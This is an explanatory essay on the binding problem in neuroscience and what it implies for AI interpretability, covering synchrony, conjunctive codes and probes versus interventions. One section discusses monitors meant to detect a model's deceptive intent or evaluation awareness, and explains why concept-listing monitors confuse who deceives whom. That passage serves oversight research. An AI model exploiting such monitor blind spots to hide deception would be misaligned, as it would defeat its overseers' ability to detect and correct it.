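# What the neuroscience binding problem debates can teach AI interpretability

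## What the binding problem is

The binding problem is the question of how a system that represents features separately keeps track of which features belong to the same object. Neuroscientists have argued about it since the early 1980s, and researchers who study the internal states of artificial networks now face it too.

A red square and a blue circle are enough to produce the binding problem. Suppose a system has four units, one each for red, blue, square and circle, and each unit's activity rises by 1 for every object in view that has its feature.

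| Scene | Red | Blue | Square | Circle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red square alone | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Blue circle alone | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Red square with blue circle | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Blue square with red circle | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The last two rows are identical. Any later stage that receives only the total has to respond to both scenes in the same way, however sophisticated or well trained it is. Extra units do not help either. If a pattern of activity across a thousand neurons replaces each unit, and the patterns are written as vectors, both scenes still give v(red) + v(blue) + v(square) + v(circle). The ambiguity grows quickly with more objects. If n objects have n different colours and n different shapes, n! scenes share one total, which makes 24 scenes for four objects and 120 for five.

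Two inputs like these, with the same features but opposite pairings, form a minimal pair. A representation that specifies which features are present but not how they are paired is called a bag of features.

The argument assumes that all the features are added into one total, and that each feature contributes the same amount whichever features accompany it. Proposed solutions give up one assumption or the other. A unit that responds only to red squares breaks the second. Neurons that fire in sync when they respond to the same object break the first, because the two objects are then represented at different times and their features are not added together.

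Frank Rosenblatt published an older version of the example in 1961. In von der Malsburg's retelling, in *Binding in Models of Perception and Brain Function*, a visual system has four neurons. One responds to a triangle anywhere in view, one to a square anywhere, one to any object in the upper half of the visual field and one to any object in the lower half. An output neuron that should detect a square in the upper half fires when the "square" and "upper" neurons are both active, so it also fires for a triangle above a square. People make the same kind of mistake, which psychologists call an illusory conjunction, when they see a display too briefly. The general term used here for a report that wrongly pairs features that are really present is a binding error.

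### Objects, places and roles

Researchers use "binding" for several tasks. The table shows one of them, joining a colour to a shape. Another is joining parts that lie in different places. *A new approach to solving the feature-binding problem in primate vision* gives the example of the letters T and L side by side, where the visual system has to represent which horizontal and vertical bars make up which letter.

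Shadlen and Movshon (1999) argued in *Synchrony Unbound* that these two tasks differ a good deal in difficulty. Colour and orientation at a single location can be bound by that location, which maps of visual space in the cortex already encode. Grouping features across space is harder because they don't share a location. In a drawing of overlapping arrows, two edges can line up and share a colour but belong to different arrows, so grouping them correctly requires some knowledge of which surface is in front. Binding by location also works only while features keep their locations, and Rosenblatt's "square anywhere" neuron doesn't preserve the square's location.

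Language poses a third task. To understand *John loves Mary*, a listener has to represent John as the one who loves and Mary as the one who is loved. This is called variable binding, and according to von der Malsburg, the term "binding" came from it by way of logic and rule-based computing. In *The necessity of connection structures in neural models of variable binding*, van der Velde and de Kamps (2015) use a calculation by the psychologist George Miller to show why listeners cannot rely only on memorized sentences. An ordinary vocabulary yields about 10^20 sentences of twenty words or fewer, while the universe is roughly 10^18 seconds old. Nearly every sentence is therefore new to its listener, who can still answer questions about who did what to whom.

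Two surveys of the field divide the binding problem in similar ways. Jerome Feldman's 2013 review distinguishes four problems: coordination, the subjective unity of perception, visual feature binding and variable binding. Adina Roskies, in 1999, separated perceptual binding (across visual space, across features and across cortical areas) from cognitive binding, such as linking the sight of an apple to the knowledge that it is edible. She also raised the possibility that different mechanisms handle different types, in which case evidence about colours and shapes may reveal little about agents and verbs. The question is still open. *Reimagining the binding problem(s) for the 21st century*, a Vision Sciences Society symposium held in May 2026, warned that there may be multiple binding problems and that subfields need to establish when they mean the same one. Percy and Gómez-Emilsson (2025),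 in *Integrated Information Theory and the Phenomenal Binding Problem*, argue that the unity of conscious experience is a separate matter, since a system's ability to combine information correctly for action does not settle whether it has a single experience.

### Two meanings of superposition

In the binding literature, superposition means that several objects are active in one representation at once, as in the total (1, 1, 1, 1). Von der Malsburg called the resulting loss of information about which features belong together the "superposition catastrophe". *On the Binding Problem in Artificial Neural Networks* (Greff, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber, 2020) illustrates it with a red apple and a green pear, whose summed features could equally describe a green apple and a red pear.

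In interpretability, the study of how trained networks work inside, superposition means that a network stores more features than it has dimensions. The usual reference is *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), by Nelson Elhage and colleagues. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, write the activity of a layer as

h = f₁w₁ + f₂w₂ + … + f_d w_d,

where each w is the direction that stands for a feature and each f is how strongly that feature is present. If h has m dimensions, at most m of the directions can be perpendicular to one another. With more features than that, some directions overlap, and a reading of one feature picks up traces of others.

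The smallest example stores two features in a single number, h = f₁ − f₂. A positive value means the first feature is present, and a negative value means the second is. The scheme fails only when both are present, because they cancel to zero, which is also the value when neither is present. If each feature occurs independently with probability p, this happens with probability p², so rare features can share a dimension with few errors.

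Superposition in either sense can occur without the other. The red-and-blue code has four features in four dimensions with no overlap, so it involves no superposition in the interpretability sense, but it still loses the pairings. A layer could also pack separate directions for "red square", "blue circle" and thousands of other combinations into a few hundred dimensions, which would be heavy superposition in the interpretability sense but would keep every pairing intact. A method that untangles overlapping directions may therefore still return a list of features without their pairings. If the features are single colours and shapes, a perfect decoder recovers the same list of values for both scenes in the minimal pair.

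The two may interact in practice. *Do VLMs Have Bad Eyes?* (2025) hypothesizes that neurons shared between features such as "red" and "square" weaken the link between objects and attributes in models that process images and text. This would be one possible cause of binding errors, alongside the additive ambiguity, which doesn't require shared neurons.

### Neurons and visual areas

A neuron sends brief electrical pulses, called spikes, to other neurons. On the conventional view, its firing rate, the number of spikes per second, carries the information. For example, a neuron tuned to vertical edges fires faster when a vertical edge appears in its receptive field, the patch of the visual field where a stimulus can change its firing.

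Neurons in V1, the primary visual cortex, have small receptive fields and respond to local features such as the orientation of a contour. Area MT (V5) lies further along the visual pathway and specialises in motion. Shadlen and Movshon give the example of a cross moving up and to the right. A motion-sensitive neuron with a small receptive field covers only one arm of the cross, so it responds to either the upward or the rightward component of the motion. Neurons in MT have larger receptive fields, receive input from many of these local detectors, and partly recover the true direction.

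It is unclear how far the brain keeps an object's features separate. Reynolds and Desimone (1999), in *The Role of Neural Mechanisms of Attention in Solving the Binding Problem*, based the physiological case on the observation that different neurons process different features of an object "to a certain extent". But in later brain imaging work, presented at the Vision Sciences Society symposium, JohnMark Taylor and Yaoda Xu could decode both colour and form from almost every region of the human ventral pathway, the chain of visual areas that supports object recognition. Those regions generally carried information about the two features but little about particular combinations of them. Imaging averages over many neurons and could miss a finer code, but the result suggests that features can share the same tissue without being paired. *Suggestions that there is no visual binding problem ignore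 evidence* argues that anyone who concludes from shared tissue that vision has no binding problem also has to explain why people sometimes see colours attached to the wrong motion.

### Inside a transformer

Most large language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives each token position a vector of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention step, which moves information between positions, and a small network (the MLP), which works on each position separately. Both steps add their result to the vector already there. In the notation of *Causal Tongue-Tie* (2026), with h for the vector that enters a layer,

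u = h + Attn(h), and then h_next = u + MLP(u).

The vector at each position is therefore a running sum of what the layers have contributed so far. Researchers call this sum the residual stream. The attention step has one or more attention heads. Each head assigns weights to the current and earlier positions and copies information from the heavily weighted ones into the current position. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into a score for every possible next token.

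This design makes binding easier in one respect, because the words of "the red square and the blue circle" start out in separate vectors. But to answer a question about the square's colour, the model has to combine information by addition at the position where it will answer. That makes binding harder, because it needs some way to select or mark the right colour along the way.

Researchers study these vectors mainly with probes and interventions. A probe is a small classifier, usually linear, trained to predict some property of the input from the network's internal activity. In an intervention, researchers change that activity and measure the effect on the output. Interventions include ablation, which removes a component or direction, and activation patching, which copies activity from one run of the model into another.

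### What an audit has to establish

An audit of a model's internal states tries to find out what the model represents, plans or suspects without relying on what it writes. Dawlah, McMillin and colleagues (2026), in *A Bag of Concepts?*, discuss monitors that would do this while the model runs, in the hope of catching strategic reasoning, deceptive intent or awareness of being under evaluation before any output appears. They point out that many of the propositions such a monitor should catch are about relations between entities, and give this pair:

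- the model plans to deceive the user
- the user plans to deceive the model

Both sentences contain the concepts *model*, *user*, *plan* and *deceive*, and only the roles differ. A monitor that lists active concepts therefore produces the same list for both, just as the four units produce the same total for both scenes. The first sentence describes a dangerous model, while the second could describe a model that has correctly noticed a fraud. An alarm tied to *deceive* would go off in both cases, and an operator who learned to ignore the false alarms would also ignore the real one.

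### Decodable and used

If a probe recovers the roles, the information is decodable, meaning that someone with access to the activity can extract it. The model's later processing may still not depend on it. *What do your logits know?* (2026) describes this as the difference between the availability of information and its causal use. Shi and colleagues extend the distinction into a scale of six levels of claim about a feature. A successful probe supports a claim near the bottom, and a claim that the feature drives behaviour requires an intervention.

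In *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026) show how wide the gap can be between what a probe can decode from a model and what the model uses. They trained small two-layer transformers on strings of nested brackets such as ([{}]), where the right closing bracket depends on which opening bracket is still unmatched. A probe could estimate nesting depth, the number of brackets currently open, from the residual stream. On the harder versions of the task, its estimates had a correlation of 0.67 with the true depth, but removing the directions it relied on did not lower the model's accuracy. Blocking a single attention link, from a closing bracket back to its matching opener, cut accuracy on widely separated pairs by 0.967 on a scale from 0 to 1, while blocking a random link cut it by 0.014. Further interventions suggested that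 the decodable directions help to compute where attention goes, so depth may play some role, but a researcher with only the probe would have identified the wrong mechanism.

The mismatch also occurs in the opposite direction. In *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, Huang and Chang (2025) studied a vision transformer, which treats patches of an image as tokens, trained to count objects. They ran it on an image with two objects and on a copy with one removed, then transferred the activity at the remaining object's position from the two-object run to the one-object run. In the middle layers, this changed the model's answer from 1 to 2, although probes at those positions recovered the count poorly. In the final layers, the probes were more than 90% accurate, but the same intervention had no effect. The study tested only one model on simple synthetic images, but it is enough to show that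 probe accuracy can't be treated as a measure of influence.

Language models can also encode the correct answer but output a wrong one. In *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026), a probe on the final layer recovered the correct answer with 0.739 accuracy, 37 times chance, on trials where the model had chosen the wrong candidate.

An auditor who tries only a linear probe might wrongly conclude that information is missing. In the code that stores two features in one number, the best linear probe never explains more than half of a feature's variance, while a simple nonlinear decoder explains nearly all of it when the features are rare.

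Recordings from the brain raise the same difficulty. If a pattern of spikes matches how an animal groups a scene, an experimenter can decode the grouping from it, but the animal's own neurons may not. Shadlen and Movshon asked advocates of binding by synchronous firing which neurons would read such a signal, and how.

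## Binding by synchronous firing

The idea that spike timing binds features together goes back to von der Malsburg's *The Correlation Theory of Brain Function* (1981). In his view, the specific deficiency of the conventional theory of the brain was that active cells had no way to express relations, such as that two of them represent parts of the same object. He suggested that each neuron carries two signals at once. Its firing rate shows how well the stimulus matches the feature it responds to, as in the conventional theory, and the timing of its spikes relative to other neurons' spikes shows which object that feature belongs to. The timing acts as a binding label, a signal added to feature representations to mark which ones belong together.

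Suppose the four units from the red-and-blue example each fire 40 times a second when active, which is once every 25 milliseconds (ms). The table gives possible spike times, in ms, over a tenth of a second.

| Unit | Red square with blue circle | Blue square with red circle |
|---|---|---|
| Red | 0, 25, 50, 75 | 0, 25, 50, 75 |
| Blue | 12, 37, 62, 87 | 12, 37, 62, 87 |
| Square | 0, 25, 50, 75 | 12, 37, 62, 87 |
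| Circle | 12, 37, 62, 87 | 0, 25, 50, 75 |

Every unit fires four spikes in both scenes, so the firing rates still show only which features are present, not how they are paired. But the square unit fires in sync with the red unit in one scene and with the blue unit in the other. The scheme's main attraction was that it needs no new neurons, since the same neuron can join different groups from one moment to the next. A brain with a dedicated neuron for every combination of features would need more neurons than it has.

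Von der Malsburg also proposed that synapses, the connections between neurons, switch rapidly between conducting and non-conducting states, depending on correlations in the fine timing of the signals. Neurons that fire together would form a temporary circuit. Laboratories went on to test a narrower version from Wolf Singer, Charles Gray, Andreas Engel and their colleagues, who proposed that neurons in areas such as V1 synchronize when they respond to parts of the same object. They linked this to gamma oscillations, rhythmic activity at roughly 30 to 80 Hz. They held that the cortex generates the rhythm itself, whereas von der Malsburg had also allowed for synchrony that comes from the stimulus.

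### The 1989 cat experiment

The finding that made the hypothesis popular appeared in *Oscillatory responses in cat visual cortex exhibit inter-columnar synchronization* (1989), by Gray, König and colleagues. They recorded from the visual cortex of anaesthetized cats, using electrodes that each picked up several neurons. In studies of this kind, experimenters measure synchrony by cross-correlation, counting how often spikes at one site occur at each interval before or after spikes at the other. A peak near an interval of zero means that the two sites tend to fire together.

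In the key comparison, the sites were about 7 mm apart and had separate receptive fields. One long bar covering both receptive fields produced the strongest correlation. Two similar but separate bars produced a weaker one, and two bars moving in opposite directions produced the weakest. The oscillations ran at 40 to 60 Hz and, on average, showed no lag between sites. As the hypothesis predicts, the neurons synchronized most when they were responding to a single object.

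However, the evidence for the effect was thin. Shadlen and Movshon counted only two cases of it in the 1989 paper, out of a much larger number of recordings. They also suggested a simpler explanation. Earlier work had shown that correlations between neurons weaken with distance across the cortex. A long bar also drives the neurons between the two sites, and these could strengthen the correlation whether or not the brain treats the bar as one object. For bars moving in opposite directions, the published data showed differences in the time course of the responses, which could have lowered the correlation on their own.

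A second laboratory found something similar in another species. Livingstone (1996), in *Oscillatory Firing and Interneuronal Correlations in Squirrel Monkey Striate Cortex*, reported correlated firing between cells up to 5 mm apart, and the correlation was often stronger when a single contour stimulated both cells. The observation is therefore probably real, but its meaning is harder to establish because an anaesthetized cat cannot report whether it sees one bar or two.

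### Signalling a grouping and computing one

Shadlen and Movshon's most basic objection was that the hypothesis explains only how the brain signals a grouping, not how it works out which features belong together, which must happen before the right neurons can synchronize. V1 neurons have small receptive fields, so they lack the information to do this for the drawing of overlapping arrows. Higher areas might compute the grouping and send it back to V1, but the known feedback connections seem too coarse to single out individual neurons. It is also unclear why V1 would need a copy of a grouping that higher areas have already computed.

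Singer offers a partial answer in *Cortical Dynamics*. Columns are small clusters of cortical neurons with similar preferences, and experience leaves stronger connections between columns whose preferred features often occur together in natural scenes. Oscillators that influence one another can fall into step, as Christiaan Huygens noticed in 1665 with pendulum clocks fixed to the same timber, and they do so more readily when the influence is stronger. Neurons that respond to aligned edges, or to parts that move together, should therefore synchronize soon after an image appears. People use the same cues to group the parts of a scene. On this account, the learned connections compute the grouping, and the synchrony is the result.

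This explanation works for scenes in which the usual cues are right. In the drawing of the arrows, the cues are wrong because neurons responding to aligned edges of the same colour should synchronize even though the edges belong to different objects. Another process would have to override the learned connections, and that process would then do the difficult part of the binding.

### Reading the timing

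Synchrony is useful as a label only if later neurons can detect it. The natural candidate for this is a coincidence detector, a neuron that fires when several of its inputs arrive together. But a neuron that fires only when the "red" and "square" neurons fire in synchrony is, in effect, a "red square" neuron. If the brain needs one for each combination, synchrony doesn't reduce the number of neurons needed. Shadlen and Movshon considered the alternative that synchronous input merely changes the firing rates of a general population of neurons. Its output would then lack the labels, and the original ambiguity would remain at the next stage.

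Singer replies that the objection assumes a bottleneck where information converges on single cells. In his view, information stays distributed all the way from the senses to the motor system. A synchronous group of neurons at one stage activates a corresponding group at the next, so no single neuron has to represent the combination.

This reply is coherent, but it requires synchrony to survive from one stage to the next. Recordings by Jia and colleagues, described in Roelfsema's *Solving the binding problem* (2023), suggest that little of it does. They compared V1 with the layer of the neighbouring area V2 that receives V1's output. Even neurons with overlapping receptive fields fired in only weak synchrony, and the V2 spikes came about 3 ms later. At 40 Hz, 3 ms is about an eighth of a cycle. After four such steps the delay is 12 ms, which in the table above is when the neurons for the other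 object fire. A later area that compared its input with activity in V1 would have to correct for the delay, and different routes through the brain have different delays.

Roelfsema developed the rival theory that neurons bind features by raising their firing rates, so he is not a neutral reviewer. But he also worked on synchrony with Singer in the 1990s, so he knows both sides of the debate.

### Coincidences by chance

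Even a good coincidence detector has to separate meaningful coincidences from accidents. Shadlen and Movshon worked through a small example, in which a neuron receives input from ten others that fire independently at an average of 10 spikes per second. Together they deliver 100 spikes per second, or an average of 0.5 in any 5 ms. The chance that at least three more spikes arrive within 5 ms after a given one is

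P = 1 − e^(−0.5) × (1 + 0.5 + 0.5²/2) ≈ 0.014.

The terms in the bracket correspond to zero, one and two further spikes. A neuron that fires whenever four inputs arrive within 5 ms would therefore fire by chance only about once a second, which is rare enough for a genuine burst of synchronous input to stand out.

Real cortical neurons have far more inputs. Shadlen and Movshon estimated that about 1,000 nearby neurons directly excite a typical one. If every input neuron still fires 10 times a second, the same formula shows how quickly the signal disappears.

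| Input neurons | Further spikes expected in 5 ms | Chance of at least three |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.5 | 0.014 |
| 100 | 5 | 0.875 |
| 1,000 | 50 | almost 1 |

With 1,000 inputs, each spike arrives with about 50 others. That number has a standard deviation of about 7, so a synchronized group of four would be indistinguishable from chance variation. A synchronized group of 50 would stand out if the other inputs were independent, but neighbouring cortical neurons receive similar inputs and tend to be active under the same conditions. Narrowing the window to 1 ms reduces the expected number to 10. But Shadlen and Movshon saw no evidence that cortical neurons can detect coincidences that precisely, and most of the experiments had counted spikes as synchronous if they fell within 10 to 20 ms of each other.

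Defenders of synchrony describe much sparser input. *Neural synchrony in cortical networks* (Gansel, 2022) cites estimates that the brain's energy supply allows the average human cortical neuron less than one spike per second. Between 50% and 90% of the spikes that reach a synapse also produce no response on the other side. If 1,000 input neurons each fire once a second and 90% of the spikes fail, 100 effective spikes arrive per second. This is the same total as in the ten-neuron example, and the chance of an accidental coincidence falls back to 0.014.

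So the argument depends on how active the neurons are. The low estimates are averages over the whole cortex, most of which is quiet at any moment, while Shadlen and Movshon were describing a patch of cortex actively responding to a stimulus. They also argued that sparse input would make a binding label largely unnecessary, because a neuron with only a few active inputs doesn't need tags to select among them.

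Gansel's second line of evidence comes from recordings of the voltage inside neurons. If inputs were independent, as in a model by Shadlen and William Newsome, the voltage should fluctuate only slightly. The recordings instead show quiet periods interrupted by large, brief jumps, which suggests that input often arrives in coordinated volleys. This supports the claim that synchronous input is common and affects neurons, but it is not evidence that the volleys mark objects.

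### Synchrony with other causes

Ordinary visual input also makes neurons fire together. A sudden visual event sets off bursts in the cortex whose onset is reliable to within a few milliseconds and which can last as little as 10 ms. The timing of these bursts is at least as precise as the synchrony in the cat experiments, and a receiving neuron would have no obvious way to distinguish the two.

Experimenters have a similar difficulty. The cross-correlation between two neurons can have a peak because the eyes made small movements, because both neurons were slightly more excitable on some trials, or because both started responding earlier on some trials. The standard correction removes only effects that recur at the same time on every trial.

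Several experiments in the late 1990s showed people displays in which only timing distinguished a figure from its background. People could see the figures, which seemed to show that the visual system groups by synchrony. Farid and Adelson (2001), in *Synchrony Does Not Promote Grouping in Temporally Structured Displays*, found a different explanation for the most striking of these results. Their display had 225 small windows of drifting dots. All the dots in a central rectangle reversed direction at the same moments, and all those around it reversed at other moments. Three people judged whether the rectangle was horizontal or vertical.

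Participants answered almost perfectly when the dots turned back by exactly 180 degrees. But dots that repeatedly reverse exactly keep landing on the same spots. Early visual processing blends successive frames, so a region with many reversals briefly has lower contrast than its surroundings. Farid and Adelson changed the angle of reversal to 140, 120 or 90 degrees, which kept the synchrony but nearly eliminated the difference in contrast. Performance fell to chance or slightly above it, because the participants had been seeing contrast.

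The experiment is about the timing of stimuli, while Singer's hypothesis is about a rhythm that the brain generates. That rhythm could still bind features if the brain kept it separate from stimulus timing, but no one has explained how a neuron would separate the two when both produce spikes a few milliseconds apart.

Singer's group and a few others found oscillating responses in about half of their recordings, but most other laboratories found them at only 2 to 5% of recording sites. Shadlen and Movshon could not explain the discrepancy. Neurons more than about 2 mm apart rarely synchronized without oscillations, so if oscillations are rare, synchrony can't be the usual way to bind the distant parts of an object. If oscillations are common, only a few labels are available, because one cycle at 40 Hz lasts 25 ms and has room for between two and five groups if spikes within 5 to 10 ms of each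 other count as synchronous.

Singer has a good answer to the low counts. A neuron can take part in a rhythm but fire on only some of its cycles, and its spikes then look random even though the surrounding population is oscillating. The usual analyses also require a steady rhythm lasting 200 ms to a second. Primates move their eyes about four times a second, so under natural conditions there may be time only for short bursts. In a simulation by Palmigiano and colleagues, bursts of a few cycles directed the flow of information as effectively as sustained oscillations did, and more flexibly.

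This reply makes the hypothesis more plausible but harder to test. If the relevant synchrony is brief and irregular, and individual neurons skip cycles, failing to detect it is no longer strong evidence against the hypothesis. The best evidence would come from experiments that measure synchrony while an animal shows how it has grouped a scene.

### Comparing synchrony with what an animal sees

Shadlen and Movshon designed such an experiment. A monkey looks at a small spot while several overlapping arrows appear. One arrow briefly turns red at one end and, after a delay, the monkey has to look at the other end of the same arrow. It can do this reliably only if it has grouped the parts of the arrow correctly. The experimenter records from two neurons and arranges the display so that their receptive fields fall on the same arrow in some trials and on different arrows in others. The hypothesis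 predicts that the two neurons will fire more synchronously in the same-arrow trials.

The most informative trials would be the ones the monkey gets wrong, because the image is the same as on correct trials and only the monkey's grouping differs. Synchrony should differ between correct and error trials if it represents the grouping, but not if it depends only on the image.

Some earlier evidence fell short of this standard. Fries and colleagues showed a different image to each eye of their cats. People shown two images this way see only one at a time. Neurons that responded to the presumably dominant image were more synchronized. But the experimenters had determined which eye was dominant in separate sessions, under different viewing conditions, so they didn't know what the cats saw during the recordings.

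Experiments with awake monkeys mostly went against the hypothesis. Lamme and Spekreijse (1998) recorded from the visual cortex of monkeys that were judging a display in which the orientation of short lines separated a figure from its background. They kept the image inside the receptive fields constant. Two sites were no more synchronized when both represented the figure, or both the background, than when one represented the figure and the other the background. Lamme and Spekreijse did not analyse error trials, and the peaks in their correlations were so broad that they may not reflect precise synchrony, as Shadlen and Movshon acknowledged.

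Other researchers tested the motion area MT. Kreiter and Singer had found that, in awake monkeys, MT neurons with overlapping receptive fields fired more synchronously in response to a single bar than to two bars of different orientations. Shadlen and Movshon thought this finding fit the hypothesis poorly, because edges of different orientations often belong together, as in the moving cross, and many MT neurons combine them.

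In 2003, Alexander Thiele and Gene Stoner showed monkeys plaids, patterns of two overlapping gratings that can look either like one moving surface or like two surfaces sliding across each other. MT neurons fired less synchronously for the plaids that look like a single surface, which is the opposite of what the binding-by-synchrony hypothesis predicts.

Palanca and DeAngelis (2005), in *Does neuronal synchrony underlie visual feature grouping?*, sampled a wider range of neuron pairs in MT and used objects that were partly hidden. Spike synchrony depended very little on whether the features belonged to the same object. Gamma synchrony in field potentials, which reflect the combined electrical activity around an electrode, could be significantly stronger for grouped features, but the difference was too small compared with the variation between recording sites to give a reliable signal. It also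 shrank when they used the occlusion to remove image differences near the receptive fields, so part of it probably came from those differences.

The curve-tracing experiment that Roelfsema describes comes close to the arrow design. A monkey looks at a fixation point with a curve attached to it. A second curve nearby is a distractor. The monkey has to mentally follow the attached curve to a red circle at its far end, then move its eyes to the circle. Electrodes record from V1 neurons with receptive fields at different places along the curves.

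Gamma synchrony did not occur. The neurons showed some synchrony, but the cross-correlation peaks were about 100 ms wide, and the correlation coefficients were around 0.01. One of the three monkeys had no measurable synchrony, although it could presumably trace curves like the others. Most importantly, average synchrony was similar whether two neurons responded to the same curve or to different curves. The experimenters could even construct displays in which grouping reduced synchrony.

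V1 neurons responding to the target curve, however, fired faster than those responding to the distractor. The increase began near the fixation point at about 113 ms and reached the far end of the curve at about 240 ms, as if moving along it. An experimenter could therefore tell which segments belonged to the target from the firing rates, but not from the synchrony. Whether the increase in firing is itself the binding mechanism is a question about attention.

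Singer's argument also applies here, since averaging over many trials could hide brief bursts of synchrony. But the task takes long enough for the monkey to trace an entire curve, and firing rates clearly reflect the grouping during that time. If the brain relied on synchrony and ignored these firing rates, it would be strange for synchrony to be so much harder to detect.

### Light pulses in mice

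The hypothesis also assumes that spikes have a greater effect on the receiving neuron when they arrive together than when they arrive at different times. Singer thinks there is ample evidence for this. According to Roelfsema, it depends on the receiving neuron's voltage. Synchrony helps when the voltage is far below the threshold for firing, but when it is already close, a few spikes are enough to make the neuron fire whether or not they arrive together.

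Mark Histed and John Maunsell tested the assumption by measuring behaviour in mice. They used optogenetics to make V1 neurons respond to light, and trained the mice to detect when light had activated those neurons. A strong 3 ms pulse produced a sharp, synchronous burst of spikes. A weak 100 ms pulse with the same total energy produced about as many spikes, but spread them out over time. The mice detected both equally well, and delivering the light in pulses at gamma frequencies made no difference.

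This experiment is an intervention, unlike a cross-correlation. The result implies that areas downstream of V1 can add up spikes over as much as 100 ms without giving extra weight to those that arrive together. In the table at the start of this section, a readout that adds up spikes over 100 ms receives four from every unit in both scenes, so it cannot recover the pairings.

The test has limits. Activating neurons directly with light differs from activating them with an image. More importantly, the mice only had to detect activity, and the brain might still use timing in tasks that require sorting features into objects. A stronger test would synchronize the neurons for one pairing of features or another, without changing their firing rates, and check whether the animal's report of the pairing changed.

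### Communication through coherence

In 2005 Pascal Fries proposed a related role for oscillations, which he called communication through coherence. When a group of neurons oscillates, it alternates between moments when input can easily make it fire and moments when inhibition blocks most input. Spikes from a second group can make it fire if they arrive at the receptive moments, but have little effect if they arrive half a cycle later (12.5 ms at 40 Hz), during inhibition. The brain could therefore switch communication between areas on or off within a fraction of a second, without changing the synapses.

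This is a proposal about routing. The oscillation only has to favour some signals over others, such as those from an attended object over those from a neighbouring one, whereas in binding by synchrony it has to specify which features form an object. Singer cites recordings from the visual system in which transmission depended on phase. When two signals compete for the same target area, the one that locks to the target's rhythm gets through.

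Several of Roelfsema's criticisms of binding by synchrony apply to routing too. Gamma synchrony within an area drops to nothing over a few millimetres, and between areas it is weak. Singer points to exceptions, including synchronized gamma oscillations in the two hemispheres, and notes that slower rhythms cover long distances more easily. But alpha oscillations, a slower rhythm at 8 to 12 Hz, weaken when a stimulus appears or a person attends to it, and some people show no clear alpha rhythm in scalp recordings. No one has reported that these people have trouble binding features.

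An experiment by Siegel and colleagues suggests how large the effect might be. Monkeys had to remember two items, and the experimenters tried to decode the items from activity in the prefrontal cortex at different phases of the gamma cycle. Decoding was about 7% better at the best phase than at the worst, and the best phases for the two items were about 5 ms apart. Both items could still be decoded at every phase with more than 90% of the maximum accuracy, so a reader restricted to one phase would receive both. The differences between phases look like, at most, a trace of separate channels. The experiment also doesn't show whether the monkeys' own neurons use these differences, because it measured only what the experimenters could decode.

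Roelfsema also cites recent results suggesting that coherence between areas may be a by-product of communication rather than a cause of it. If one area drives another with rhythmic input, the two will be coherent whether or not coherence helps transmit the signal.

### What remains of the hypothesis

Experiments have refuted the claim that gamma synchrony in V1 and MT is the general signal that marks which features belong to the same object. In the tasks where researchers could compare synchrony with a known grouping, synchrony was unrelated to the grouping, too weak to be useful, or the opposite of what the claim predicts. Shadlen and Movshon's theoretical objections alone would not have settled the matter, since Singer and Gansel have reasonable answers to several of them.

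The role of precise timing in learning is much better established. Synapses tend to strengthen when the sending neuron fires shortly before the receiving one and to weaken when the order is reversed, so differences of a few milliseconds have lasting effects. Singer describes this as common ground between supporters and critics. Gansel builds on it with a new hypothesis, in which neurons that repeatedly receive the same sequence of inputs learn to respond to its beginning. Neurons with coherent inputs would then come to fire together, wherever they are in the network, without an oscillation to coordinate them. This could explain how familiar events come to trigger synchronous firing. It explains unfamiliar pairings less well, such as the first blue square that someone sees next to a red circle, because there has been no repetition to learn from. Gansel attributes this more flexible binding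 to oscillations.

The experiments suggest that visual cortex doesn't use a timing code for the groupings that researchers tested. They don't show that such a code is impossible, and engineers have built artificial networks of oscillating units that separate objects by timing.

The original claim also still has supporters. *Singer and Melloni's Large-Scale Synchrony*, a Closer To Truth summary that the neuroscientist Lucia Melloni checked in July 2025, describes a theory of consciousness in which synchrony binds features such as colour and motion. Von der Malsburg himself has shifted his emphasis, arguing in *Concerning the Neuronal Code* (2018) that the neural code consists of "structured net fragments", pieces of network that form through self-organization. This is closer to the rapidly switching synapses of his 1981 paper than to the spike timing that made it famous.

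## Units that code for combinations, in cortex and in sparse autoencoders

In a conjunctive code, a unit or direction stands for a combination of features rather than a single feature, which preserves the pairing without any timing signal. Suppose we replace the four units in the red-and-blue example with units for red square, red circle, blue square and blue circle. A red square with a blue circle now gives (1, 0, 0, 1), and a blue square with a red circle gives (0, 1, 1, 0).

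The visual cortex has many neurons that code for combinations of features. Roelfsema gives the example of a neuron that fires only for lines that are both red and vertical. He calls the combinations these neurons represent "base groupings". The visual cortex detects them quickly because the grouping is already built into its wiring, and the first wave of activity through the visual areas is enough to trigger it.

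### The objection from numbers

Suppose objects vary along ten dimensions, such as colour, shape, size and direction of motion, with ten values each. A hundred units can represent every value separately. One unit for each complete combination would take 10^10, or ten billion, units, a problem known as the combinatorial explosion. The entire human cerebral cortex has about 16 billion neurons, and a separate set of units for each of 1,000 places in the visual field would bring the total to ten trillion.

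Dedicated units also generalize badly. If one unit stands for red triangles and an unrelated one for green triangles, nothing in the code shows that both are triangles. As *Synchrony in the Eye of the Beholder* explains, a code that reuses one "triangle" representation keeps that relation and can represent new combinations of familiar colours and shapes, but it has to bind each colour to the right shape.

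Roelfsema adds a problem that more neurons would not solve. A neuron that responds to zebras responds to many different pictures of them, so its activity cannot specify which contours in a particular picture belong to the zebra, and there is probably no neuron for that exact arrangement. He concludes that the brain also needs a slower, more flexible kind of grouping.

### Partial combinations

The count of ten billion is based on one neuron for each complete combination, but a pattern across many neurons can carry far more information than a single neuron can. There are about 5 × 10^19 ways to choose two different objects from the ten billion, and 66 on-or-off neurons have more possible patterns than that. A code that assigned those patterns arbitrarily would be hard to use, because similar scenes would have unrelated patterns. The practical question is how large the combinations have to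 be.

| Each unit stands for | Units needed |
|---|---|
| One value | 100 |
| A pair of values from two dimensions | 4,500 |
| Three values from three dimensions | 120,000 |
| A complete combination of ten values | 10,000,000,000 |

Units that code for pairs of values are enough for any scene with two objects, because they indicate which values go together on any two dimensions. They can fail in scenes with more objects. Suppose one scene has a large red square, a small red circle, a small blue square and a large blue circle, and another has the same coloured shapes with large and small swapped. Both scenes contain every pairing of colour with shape, colour with size and shape with size exactly once, so the pair units respond identically. Units that code for combinations of three values would respond differently to the two scenes.

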